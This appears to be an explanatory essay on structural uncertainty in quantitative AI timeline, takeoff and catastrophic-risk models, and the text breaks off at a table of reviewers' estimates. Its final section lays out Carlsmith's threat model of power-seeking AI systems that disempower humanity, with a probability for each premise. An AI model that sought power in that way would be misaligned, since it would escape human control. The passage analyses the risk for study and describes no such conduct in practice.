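# What disagreement among AI risk models reveals about structural uncertainty

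## What structural uncertainty is

Researchers often forecast advanced AI with quantitative models, which use equations to turn measurements of past progress into a date, a speed or a probability. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which causes such a model should include and which equations should link them. Changing these choices can move a forecast by years, even when the data stay the same.

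METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) extends this trend under two different assumptions. The first is that the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, in which case it reaches one-month tasks in 2029. The second is that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of the computation an AI company uses for research and training, so that if one halves, the other halves. OpenAI's spending projections imply that growth in computation will slow from about 2028, which would delay one-month tasks to 2033. At 80% success, the two forecasts are seven years apart.

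We cannot tell from METR's record which version is right. Horizon and computation both grew at steady rates over those years, so a trend line against time fits about as well as one against computation. Whitfill and colleagues tried to test the question separately using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share their algorithms but differ in computation. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose with computation in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top, but the researchers do not regard this result as decisive.

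The two forecasts differ in more than their equations, because only the second uses OpenAI's spending projection. The first has no term for computation, so it could not use that figure. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, the two forecasts agree. The four-year gap between them therefore requires both the new equation and the new figure.

### Inputs, parameters and structure

Suppose a driver estimates how long a 300-kilometre trip will take by dividing the distance by a speed of 100 kilometres an hour. The distance is an *input*, a fact about the case that comes from outside the model. The speed is a *parameter*, a number inside the model that governs how the input turns into an answer. The *structure* is the rule that travel time equals distance divided by speed and depends on nothing else.

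If the speed could be anything from 90 to 110, the trip takes between 2 hours 44 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. That range reflects *parametric uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the numbers put into a model, such as the speed or the distance, when the model's form is taken as given. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the form itself. Perhaps the car is electric and needs 45 minutes at a charger on any long trip. Then the answer is 3 hours 45 minutes, which lies outside the range, and a more careful estimate of the speed would not have produced it.

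A parameter can also hide a structural mistake. A driver who calculates average speed from past 300-kilometre trips, including charging time, gets 80 kilometres an hour, and the simple rule then predicts such trips correctly. But it predicts an hour and a quarter for a 100-kilometre trip, which takes only an hour because it needs no charging. The two forecasts from METR's record likewise match as long as computation grows as it did in the past, and diverge when that growth slows.

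In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, the statistician David Draper (1995) formally distinguishes a model's structure from its parameters. He writes a model as M = (S, θ), where S stands for the structural assumptions and θ for parameters whose meaning depends on S. Analysts routinely report their uncertainty about θ, but they commonly search the data for a single best S and then proceed as if it were known to be correct. Draper argues that this usually makes their error bands too narrow.

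The meaning of θ depends on S, which causes problems in practice. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, meaning an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. One of the group's forecasters prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Switching to a plain exponential, with every other parameter unchanged, moved the AC date five years later, to 2034. Keeping the exponential but setting the doubling time to about four months, closer to METR's recent pace, moved the date most of the way back, to 2030. The forecaster also doubted whether the other parameters should have stayed the same after the switch, since the horizon required for an AC has to be reconsidered once the shape of the trend changes.

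The boundary between structural and parameter uncertainty can shift. If a larger model includes a parameter for how much easier each doubling gets, whether growth is exponential or superexponential becomes a question about that parameter's value. Draper calls this continuous model expansion and recommends it where possible. The structural share of a disagreement therefore depends partly on how the modeler chose to write the equations.

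Even the data depend on structural assumptions. A time horizon is a statistical estimate, and METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and refits METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The paper does not dispute the exponential growth over time, but two forecasters who both use METR's data may already be starting from different time horizon estimates.

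### Variance within models and between them

When several models answer the same question, a standard identity, the law of total variance, divides the combined uncertainty in two:

total variance = average variance within models + variance between model means

In symbols, with weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each model and μ for the weighted mean of them all:

Var = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

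Suppose two imaginary models predict when some AI milestone will arrive, and each gets half the weight. Model A has a mean of 2029 and a standard deviation of 2 years, and model B has a mean of 2039 and a standard deviation of 4 years. The variances within the models are 4 and 16, which average to 10. The combined mean is 2034, five years from each model's mean, so the variance between the models is 25. Draper calls these two parts within-structure and between-structure variance. They add up to 35, which gives a combined standard deviation of about 5.9 years. A forecaster who uses only model A treats the between-structure variance as zero.

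The 25 depends on which models are included and how they are weighted, so it is not the amount of structural uncertainty. A few variations show this, using model C, with a mean of 2034 and a standard deviation of 3 years, and model D, with a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 4 years.

| Models and weights | Combined mean | Within | Between | Total | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
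| A alone | 2029 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| A and B, equal | 2034 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 5.9 |
| A at 80%, B at 20% | 2031 | 6.4 | 16 | 22.4 | 4.7 |
| A, a copy of A, and B, equal | 2032 | 8 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 5.5 |
| A, B and C, equal | 2034 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 5.1 |
| A, B and D, equal | 2043 | 12 | 166.9 | 178.9 | 13.4 |

The rows reflect the same knowledge about AI and differ only in which models they include. Adding a variant of A lowered the between part slightly, while adding a model from one more group with unusual views raised it more than sixfold. Draper regards the choice of which structures to list as the step most likely to look like a mistake afterwards. A structure left off the list has a weight of zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

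Draper used oil forecasting as a real example. In 1980 a working group at Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios, or sets of assumptions about the inputs. Its report concentrated on one "reference" scenario, under which the models' forecasts of the 1986 price averaged about $39 a barrel, and the differences among them implied 90% limits of about $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper then included all twelve scenarios, weighting each by how many unusual conditions it required, and added his own allowance for forecasting error within each model. The total variance was 895, a standard deviation of about $30. Differences between scenarios accounted for 354 of the variance, differences between models under the same scenario for 363, and error within models for 178. A price of $13 was still unlikely by this calculation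 but well within the range of possibility, and all the information Draper used had existed in 1980.

*Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) shows that when the total is split into three terms, the sizes of the parts can depend on the order in which the analyst takes the sources of uncertainty, although the total stays fixed. Draper took scenarios first, so his 363 for models includes variation that arises because the models react differently to the same scenario. If he had taken models first, he would have assigned that variation to scenarios. Anyone who says that 40% of the uncertainty in a forecast is structural should also say in what order they took the sources.

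Variance is also an awkward measure for forecasts of AI dates, which tend to have long tails on the late side. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project gives a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. If a forecast leaves some probability that the milestone never arrives, it has no finite mean date, so comparisons have to use medians or other percentiles.

### M-closed and M-open

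The meaning of a weight of one half on model A depends on what the forecaster assumes about the list of models. In an *M-closed* problem (M stands for the set of models), one of the listed models is true, but nobody knows which. In an *M-open* problem, none of them is true, and nobody can write down the true one. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) traces the terms to Bernardo and Smith in 1994. An intermediate category, *M-complete*, covers cases where people can conceive of the true model but cannot put it on the list. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not entirely agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open.

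If the problem is M-closed, one of the models is true, and a weight of one half on model A means a 50% probability that A is true. With enough evidence to distinguish the models, the weight moves to the true one and the between-model variance shrinks to zero. Until then, a wide gap between the models fairly reflects what remains unsettled.

In an M-open problem, a model's weight cannot be the probability that the model is true, since that probability is zero for every model listed. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls this a "perceived logical tension" and assigns weights anyway, although it considers M-open the more realistic setting for economics. Assigning weights can be useful in practice because an average of wrong models can predict better than any one of them alone.

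The more serious difficulty is that the weights can settle on one wrong model as data come in. Under Bayesian model averaging, the textbook method, each model's weight is its probability given the data. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) points out that when the true model is missing, this method eventually puts all the weight on the listed model closest to the truth. Suppose models A and B are both wrong, but A is slightly closer. With enough data, the weight on A goes to 1, the between-model variance falls from 25 to 0, and the total variance falls from 35 to 4. The forecaster then announces 2029, give or take two years. The forecast no longer shows any disagreement, although A's structure is still wrong.

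METR's record has already produced a similar case. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of fifteen leading AI systems and found that growth had passed its fastest point in June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, though the two fits minimise different kinds of error, and Ge and colleagues say that data alone cannot rule out either shape. Then, in March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, as The Decoder reported, and the plot was still rising exponentially at its last update in May. That counts heavily against an S-curve with a 2025 midpoint. If one of the two curves had to be true, we would now choose the exponential. But a horizon that grows in proportion to computation would have produced much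 the same record, and it gives a different date for the one-month task.

The people who build AI forecasts mostly write as if their problem were M-open. The AI Futures Project says that no model, including its own, deserves complete trust. One of its forecasters moved the model's median AC date of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that it leaves out. That adjustment of about a year and a half is a judgement about missing structure rather than the result of comparing published models.

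### Three families of AI model

Timeline models give a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. Takeoff models describe how fast AI improves once it does much of AI research itself. Catastrophic-risk models estimate how likely advanced AI is to lead to a disaster such as human extinction.

In each family the *spread*, the distance between different models' answers to the same question, can be very large. Some of it comes from people defining the milestone differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, finds that a substantial part remains even when definitions and information are the same. Colleagues with similar training, working from the same data, often disagree widely about when advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be. They may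 disagree about how AI progress works, or they may agree on the mechanism but put different numbers into it. Models can also agree closely because they all leave out the same cause. The spread between models may therefore not measure what forecasters do not know about structure.

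## How AI timeline and takeoff models work and what they predict

Timeline and takeoff models mostly use the same few measurements. They differ in structure and in the milestone they forecast, so two published dates can differ for several reasons at once.

### The inputs that most models share

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By 2024 the training compute of the leading systems was growing four- to fivefold a year, mostly because companies were spending about two and a half times as much each year, and partly because chips were delivering more computation per dollar. In recent years, algorithmic progress has also cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year.

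Modelers usually combine the two into *effective compute*:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the quality of the algorithms, on a scale where doubling it has the same effect as doubling the computation. Multiplying the growth rates above shows that effective compute was growing by a factor of about 12 a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). The definition is convenient, but it makes the structural assumption that every new idea in AI is equivalent to more computation. It cannot represent an idea that lets AI do something no amount of computation would have achieved with older methods.

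METR's time horizons are the other widely used measurement, although only models from 2025 onwards could use them. The remaining numbers, such as how steeply the returns to research diminish or how much a coding AI speeds up a laboratory, come from a few studies and surveys and a lot of guesswork. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses.

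### Compute requirements anchored to the brain

The oldest quantitative approach is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and when computers will match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each arrived at the late 2020s. The model has one threshold and one rising line for computer power, and the forecast is the date when they cross.

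Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, known as Bio Anchors, estimates the computation needed to train, rather than run, a system like the brain. It uses this to forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra begins with several biological quantities, or anchors, that might indicate the training requirement. They include the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime and the computation evolution performed on the way to the human brain. Other anchors use the number of parameters in a brain or a genome, together with an assumption about how much thinking the system has to do at each step of its training. Each anchor gives a distribution over the computation required. Cotra weights these distributions and combines them with projections of algorithmic progress, chip prices and how much a developer would be willing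 to spend. The probability that transformative AI exists by a given year is then the probability that someone can afford the required computation by that year.

The anchors are very far apart. A review of timeline models by the research organisation Epoch AI puts the low end of the lifetime anchor at 10²⁴ FLOP and the high end of the evolution anchor at 10⁵². Steady exponential growth in effective compute turns large differences in requirements into much smaller differences in dates. A requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by seven and a half years if it grows 2.5-fold. The combined forecast gives transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Other accounts of the same model put the median at 2050 or 2053.

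Cotra's weights on the anchors are weights on structures, in Draper's sense. The lifetime and evolution anchors embody different theories of why intelligence takes so much computation to produce, and Bio Anchors averages over them before reporting any result. Bio Anchors therefore already contains some of the disagreement that would appear between models if each anchor were a separate author's model.

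### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Bio Anchors attributes progress to human researchers and their budgets, and leaves out the speedup that should come when AI can do part of the research. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) includes this feedback in a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. The simulation follows progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means using the AI would be profitable and organisations could adapt their work to it within a year. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

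The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute AGI needs than the 20% system. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The speed is how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run grows.

With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.4 later, when the largest training run can no longer use a growing share of the world's chips. The average is about 0.5, so takeoff, which spans four orders of magnitude, lasts eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment, with additional bottlenecks, lengthens this to twelve. Davidson then adds a single feedback, in which AI takes over research and other work as it becomes able to. This shortens takeoff from twelve years to five over the same four orders of magnitude.

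Davidson models the feedback by dividing software research, hardware research and the wider economy into many tasks, with AI taking over more of them as effective compute rises. The tasks that still need people limit how much automating the others helps. Economists represent this with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function, in which a surplus of one kind of work only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Diminishing returns also slow progress, since each doubling of software or chip quality takes more research than the one before. Automation also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

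These results use best-guess parameters. Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with parameters drawn at random from their distributions. The median takeoff fell to 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th of 12.5. One reason is that the parameters are not drawn independently. If AGI needs only three orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap between 20% and 100% automation cannot be four orders of magnitude. Another reason is that some draws make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so much of that research is already automated when takeoff begins.

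The model's Monte Carlo median for AGI is 2043, ten years before the 2053 that Davidson quotes for Bio Anchors, although both models use the same distribution for the training requirement. Part of the difference comes from added structure, which includes feedback from automation and the option of running very many AI copies to make up for lower ability. Another part comes from a higher ceiling on what a developer would spend, which is closer to an input than to a structural change. The same model gives about 2040 with best-guess parameters, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the interactive version, reports a median of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years.

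Newer data change the forecast by more than that. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Using the faster growth in compute and algorithms described above moves the best-guess date from 2040 to late 2034. Newer data also lower the training requirement, originally 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The leading systems of late 2024 used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and benchmarks and surveys of researchers suggest that they could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's central estimates, full automation requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute than 1% automation. If the 2024 systems could automate 2.5% of tasks, a little over five orders of magnitude remain, which puts the requirement at about 2 × 10³² FLOP. This revision alone moves the best-guess date to 2032, and both revisions together move it to late 2028. The average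 over cautious and aggressive scenarios is around 2030.

The forecast moved from 2040 to 2028 without any new equations. The growth rates behind the shift are measurements, but the 2.5% is a judgement, and it accounts for at least as much of the change.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places the same kind of compute requirement inside a model of the whole economy. It has three modules, linked in a loop:

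1. An AI development module turns investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute.
2. An automation module converts this into the share of labour tasks that AI can perform and the number of "digital workers" available for each.
3. A macroeconomic module calculates output, part of which goes back into AI.

GATE's largest structural difference from the Full Takeoff Model is how it determines investment. Davidson has to assume how quickly investment will rise once people see what AI can do. GATE instead derives investment from the choices of an imaginary planner, who maximises the present value of everyone's consumption, subject to the costs of expanding capacity quickly. In the basic version, the planner foresees the whole course of AI development, which no real investor does. In an optional add-on, the planner is unsure how much compute automation requires and learns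 over time. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to slow investment.

With its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. Neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model includes training data as a separate input. If a shortage of suitable data slows AI progress, both models' forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

### Extending a trend

A forecaster can also skip the mechanism and extend a single measured trend until it reaches a threshold. For METR's time horizons with a constant doubling time, the arithmetic is:

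time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

If AI's time horizon starts at two hours and doubles every seven months, it reaches one month of human work (about 167 hours) in three years and nine months, one year of work in just under six years, and 125 years of work in just under ten. All three thresholds appear in discussions of what it would take to automate coding, and METR's data cannot be used to choose between them.

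Forecasts depend on the shape of the curve as much as on the threshold. Some forecasters argue that growth must be superexponential, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. A sudden jump late in an otherwise exponential trend could also produce an infinite horizon, so the argument does not establish how fast the curve bends today.

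The *Timelines Forecast*, published with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, built on this method. It forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The model extends METR's trend and adds a speed-up from AI's own contribution to research. With median parameters, it gives January 2027 if the horizon grows superexponentially and September 2028 if it grows exponentially.

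Extrapolating revenue is a cruder method. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. If revenue only tripled each year, it would get there in 2033, and if it doubled, in 2038. Growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI. The method's supporters reply that AI could be the exception because in principle it can do any kind of work.

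Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. A forecaster could then ask when every engineer will be ten times as productive. That milestone is closer to the automation of research than any benchmark time horizon is. This approach would require a good study of coding uplift every six months for several years, and no such series existed when Kokotajlo proposed the idea at the end of 2025.

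Models with even less structure give much later dates. Davidson's earlier work on *semi-informative priors* ignores what AI systems can do and treats each year of research as a trial that has so far failed. If the chance of success in the first year was p, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1 ÷ (n + 1/p). If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a field, and p is 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is about 4%. Laplace's rule of succession, which sets p to 1/2, gives about 20%. Davidson averages over many such choices, including trials measured in researchers or computation instead of years. Epoch AI reports the result as 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, which puts the median after 2100. The probabilities are low because the method responds only to success or another year without it, and not to evidence of progress such as rising benchmark scores.

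### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses METR's trend to locate the threshold. It uses the task-based automation and diminishing returns of the Full Takeoff Model to calculate how quickly AI reaches that threshold and what happens next. The model uses the same equations throughout, but the AI Futures Project describes the results in three stages.

Stage 1 covers the automation of coding and ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The model first simulates AI progress without any help from AI to find the effective compute at each date in METR's record. This lets it express time horizon as a function of effective compute instead of date. It then extends that function to the horizon an AC would need, which gives the effective compute at which one appears. If spending on chips slows down, the AC comes later, as in Whitfill and colleagues' second forecast. The required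 horizon is a judgement, and the forecasters disagree on it. Eli Lifland sets it at about 125 years of human work, and Kokotajlo sets it considerably lower.

The threshold also fixes how much of the coding AI can do along the way. The share of automated tasks follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at the AC and fits an estimate of today's coding uplift. More coding then allows more experiments, but these also need computation. The model combines coding labour L and experiment compute C in a CES function:

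experiment throughput = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets the importance of compute, and a negative ρ (the default is −0.155) means that each input limits the usefulness of the other. The model also takes roughly the square root of coding labour before applying the formula, because a hundred programmers working in parallel do not finish a project a hundred times sooner than one. With equal weights and no extra compute, a hundredfold increase in coding labour raises throughput only about 2.9-fold.

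In Stage 2, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Multiplying taste by experiment throughput gives the total research effort. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and AI's taste rises with its effective compute. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, which raises average taste only slightly, and later everyone relies on the AI's taste. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research.

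Stage 3 covers the progress from there to *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), which surpasses the best humans at virtually every cognitive task by twice as much as they surpass the median professional. The results for this stage depend mostly on assumptions about taste, which extrapolate far beyond any data. Extending the human scale implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much from an experiment. The model caps taste, which lowers such figures, but no one has observed a researcher anywhere near that level.

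The median date for an AC is late 2030 with Lifland's parameters and 2029 with Kokotajlo's, though Kokotajlo adjusts his to 2030 based on his own judgement. The group's April model predicted a superhuman coder three to five years earlier than the new model does, mainly because it used a higher estimate of the speed-up from partial automation.

The step from AC to ASI takes less than a year in 26% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters and less than three years in 43%. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. The median is about five years in the simulations and two years in Lifland's own forecast.

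The date an AC arrives also affects how fast takeoff goes. One parameter sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, with 1 meaning no easier. In the online version of the model, a value of 0.90 gives a takeoff of 2.7 years. A value of 0.99 delays the AC to January 2040, and ASI follows four years and two months later. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead delays the AC to December 2039, with the same interval to ASI. Both parameters concern only coding, so takeoff lengthens mostly because it starts when the compute supply is growing more slowly.

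Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about the parameters. If he is right, better measurements would not bring takeoff forecasts much closer together for now.

### When software progress accelerates

A *software intelligence explosion* is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with hardware held fixed. Whether one happens depends on a contest that a standard growth equation describes:

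dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

S is the level of software, R is research effort, and β measures how much harder improvements become as software advances. Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate = R ÷ S^β

If research effort stays constant, growth slows. With β at 0.315, the median value in the AI Futures Model, a tenfold improvement in software roughly halves the growth rate.

Once AI does all the research, better software also means better researchers, so R depends on S. Suppose research effort rises as S^m, meaning that it doubles m times for each doubling of software. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β). Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, continues at a constant rate if they are equal and slows down if m is smaller. The ratio m/β is often called r, so the condition for an explosion is r > 1.

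The same equation shows how the pace changes over time. For research effort to double, software has to improve by a factor of 2^(1/m). Over that stretch the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − β/m), and the time needed for the next doubling changes by the inverse:

b = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(1/r − 1)

So b is how long each doubling of research effort takes relative to the one before. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, r was 2.77 in one part of the calculation and 1.56 in another, which puts b between 0.64 and 0.78. In the median case of the AI Futures Model, m is about 0.248 and b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last when only research taste improves.

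If the first doubling takes 6 months, n doublings take 6 × (1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b) months in total. Ten doublings multiply research effort by about a thousand.

| b | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 week | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 years 7 months | 13 years |

At b = 0.7, even infinitely many doublings would take only 20 months, so the equation must fail before then, as software approaches whatever limit it has. The example also leaves out compute growth. The full AI Futures Model includes it, which is why many of its simulations reach ASI within a few years even though most have a b above 1. The simulations also vary widely around the median. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of them, and b is below 0.7 in 17%.

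*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of AI 2027, uses a less formal method. It assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute. For each later milestone, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then divides by how much AI speeds up the work. For example, it estimates that people would take a median of 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a *superintelligent AI researcher*, which surpasses the best human researchers by a wide margin. It also estimates that AI makes research 25 times as fast at the start of that step and 250 times as fast at the end. If the multiplier rises by a constant percentage with each unit of progress, the step takes about three and a half months. The median dates are July 2027 for the SAR and November 2027 for the superintelligent AI researcher. The median for superintelligence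 is April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

Most of these figures come from reasoning about cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be an SAR, and a 30% chance that getting from one to the other will require solving a scientific problem that would take people about five years. They estimate that making coding about 100 times as fast would make research only 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. In the CES example above, a similar increase in coding gave a gain in experiments of about 2.9. The two forecasts agree fairly well on how much automated coding helps, but differ much more on how quickly AI's research taste improves afterwards.

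Davidson and Tom Houlden studied how large a software intelligence explosion could become in 2025 work. To assess whether progress would accelerate, they start instead from the rate at which AI systems have come to need less computation for the same performance. When an AI needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so research effort doubles each time software efficiency does. That sets m to 1, and progress accelerates if β is below 1. They then raise the estimate, because better software also makes each AI more capable, and express the gain as an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit and estimates taste directly. Both groups use the same growth equation but apply it using different real-world quantities, and historical data on one provide little evidence about the other.

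We also can't infer much about the size of an explosion from its speed. With b = 0.7, ten doublings take 19 months and twenty take 20, so the last ten add about a month but multiply the outcome by about a thousand. The size depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

### The models compared

As of early 2026, the central estimates of compute-based models fall in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. The medians below are for different milestones, so a later date does not always mean a forecast of slower progress.

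| Model | Date | Structure | Main inputs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988, revised 1999 | Computers match the brain | Brain operations, hardware trend | Human-level AI in 2010, later 2040 |
| Kurzweil; Legg | About 2000 | Computers match the brain | Brain operations, hardware trend | AGI in the late 2020s |
| Cotra's Bio Anchors | 2020 | Affordable effective compute reaches a training requirement | Biological anchors, chip prices, spending, algorithmic progress | Transformative AI in 2050–2053 |
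| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 2021 | Repeated trials without success | Years or amount of past research | AGI after 2100 |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | 2023 | Training requirement, research automation, diminishing returns | Effective compute, investment, gap from 20% to 100% automation | AGI in 2043, takeoff of 3 years; AGI around 2030 on newer data |
| Epoch AI's GATE | March 2025 | Training requirement within an economy that chooses its investment | Effective compute, research returns, costs of expansion | AGI in 2034 |
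| AI 2027 timelines | April 2025 | Horizon trend with an AI speed-up | METR's horizons, judgement | Superhuman coder in 2027–2028 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast | April 2025 | Human research time divided by AI speed-up, compute fixed | Judgement, surveys of researchers | About 1 year from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | Software growth equation, compute fixed | Trends in algorithmic efficiency | Concerns the size of an explosion, not a date |
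| Revenue trend | Late 2025 | Exponential growth to the size of the world economy | AI company revenue | End of 2031 |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Horizon threshold, automation of coding and taste, diminishing returns | METR's horizons, compute and labour forecasts, judgement | AC in late 2030 (Lifland) or 2029 (Kokotajlo) |

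## How catastrophic risk is modelled and how far the estimates spread

Timeline models can start from measurements such as training compute and METR's time horizons, but catastrophe models have no comparable record, so nearly every number in them is a judgement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that without such evidence, experts often give their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, commonly called *p(doom)*. Modelers try to improve on a single guess by splitting the catastrophe into steps and estimating each one.

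### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems by 2070, causing an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which could happen without everyone dying.

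His argument concerns *APS systems*, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It also makes plans to achieve objectives, and its model of the world includes what it could do with power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
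|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
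| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds however closely the premises are related, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

Carlsmith gives two of the premises only 40%. On alignment, he expects that a system with no tendency at all to seek power would be very hard to build. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and testing should expose many of those in which it behaves badly. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of ending human control and might push governments to act.

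Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for cases that break a premise, such as accidental deployment. The 5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe, and excludes others, such as people misusing AI they still control. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

He also tried low and high values for every premise, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

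### Other people's numbers for the same chain

Open Philanthropy then asked other people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the results. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 *superforecasters*, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. The table lists everyone who gave a figure for all six premises.

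| Reviewer | APS systems | Incentives | Alignment harder | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
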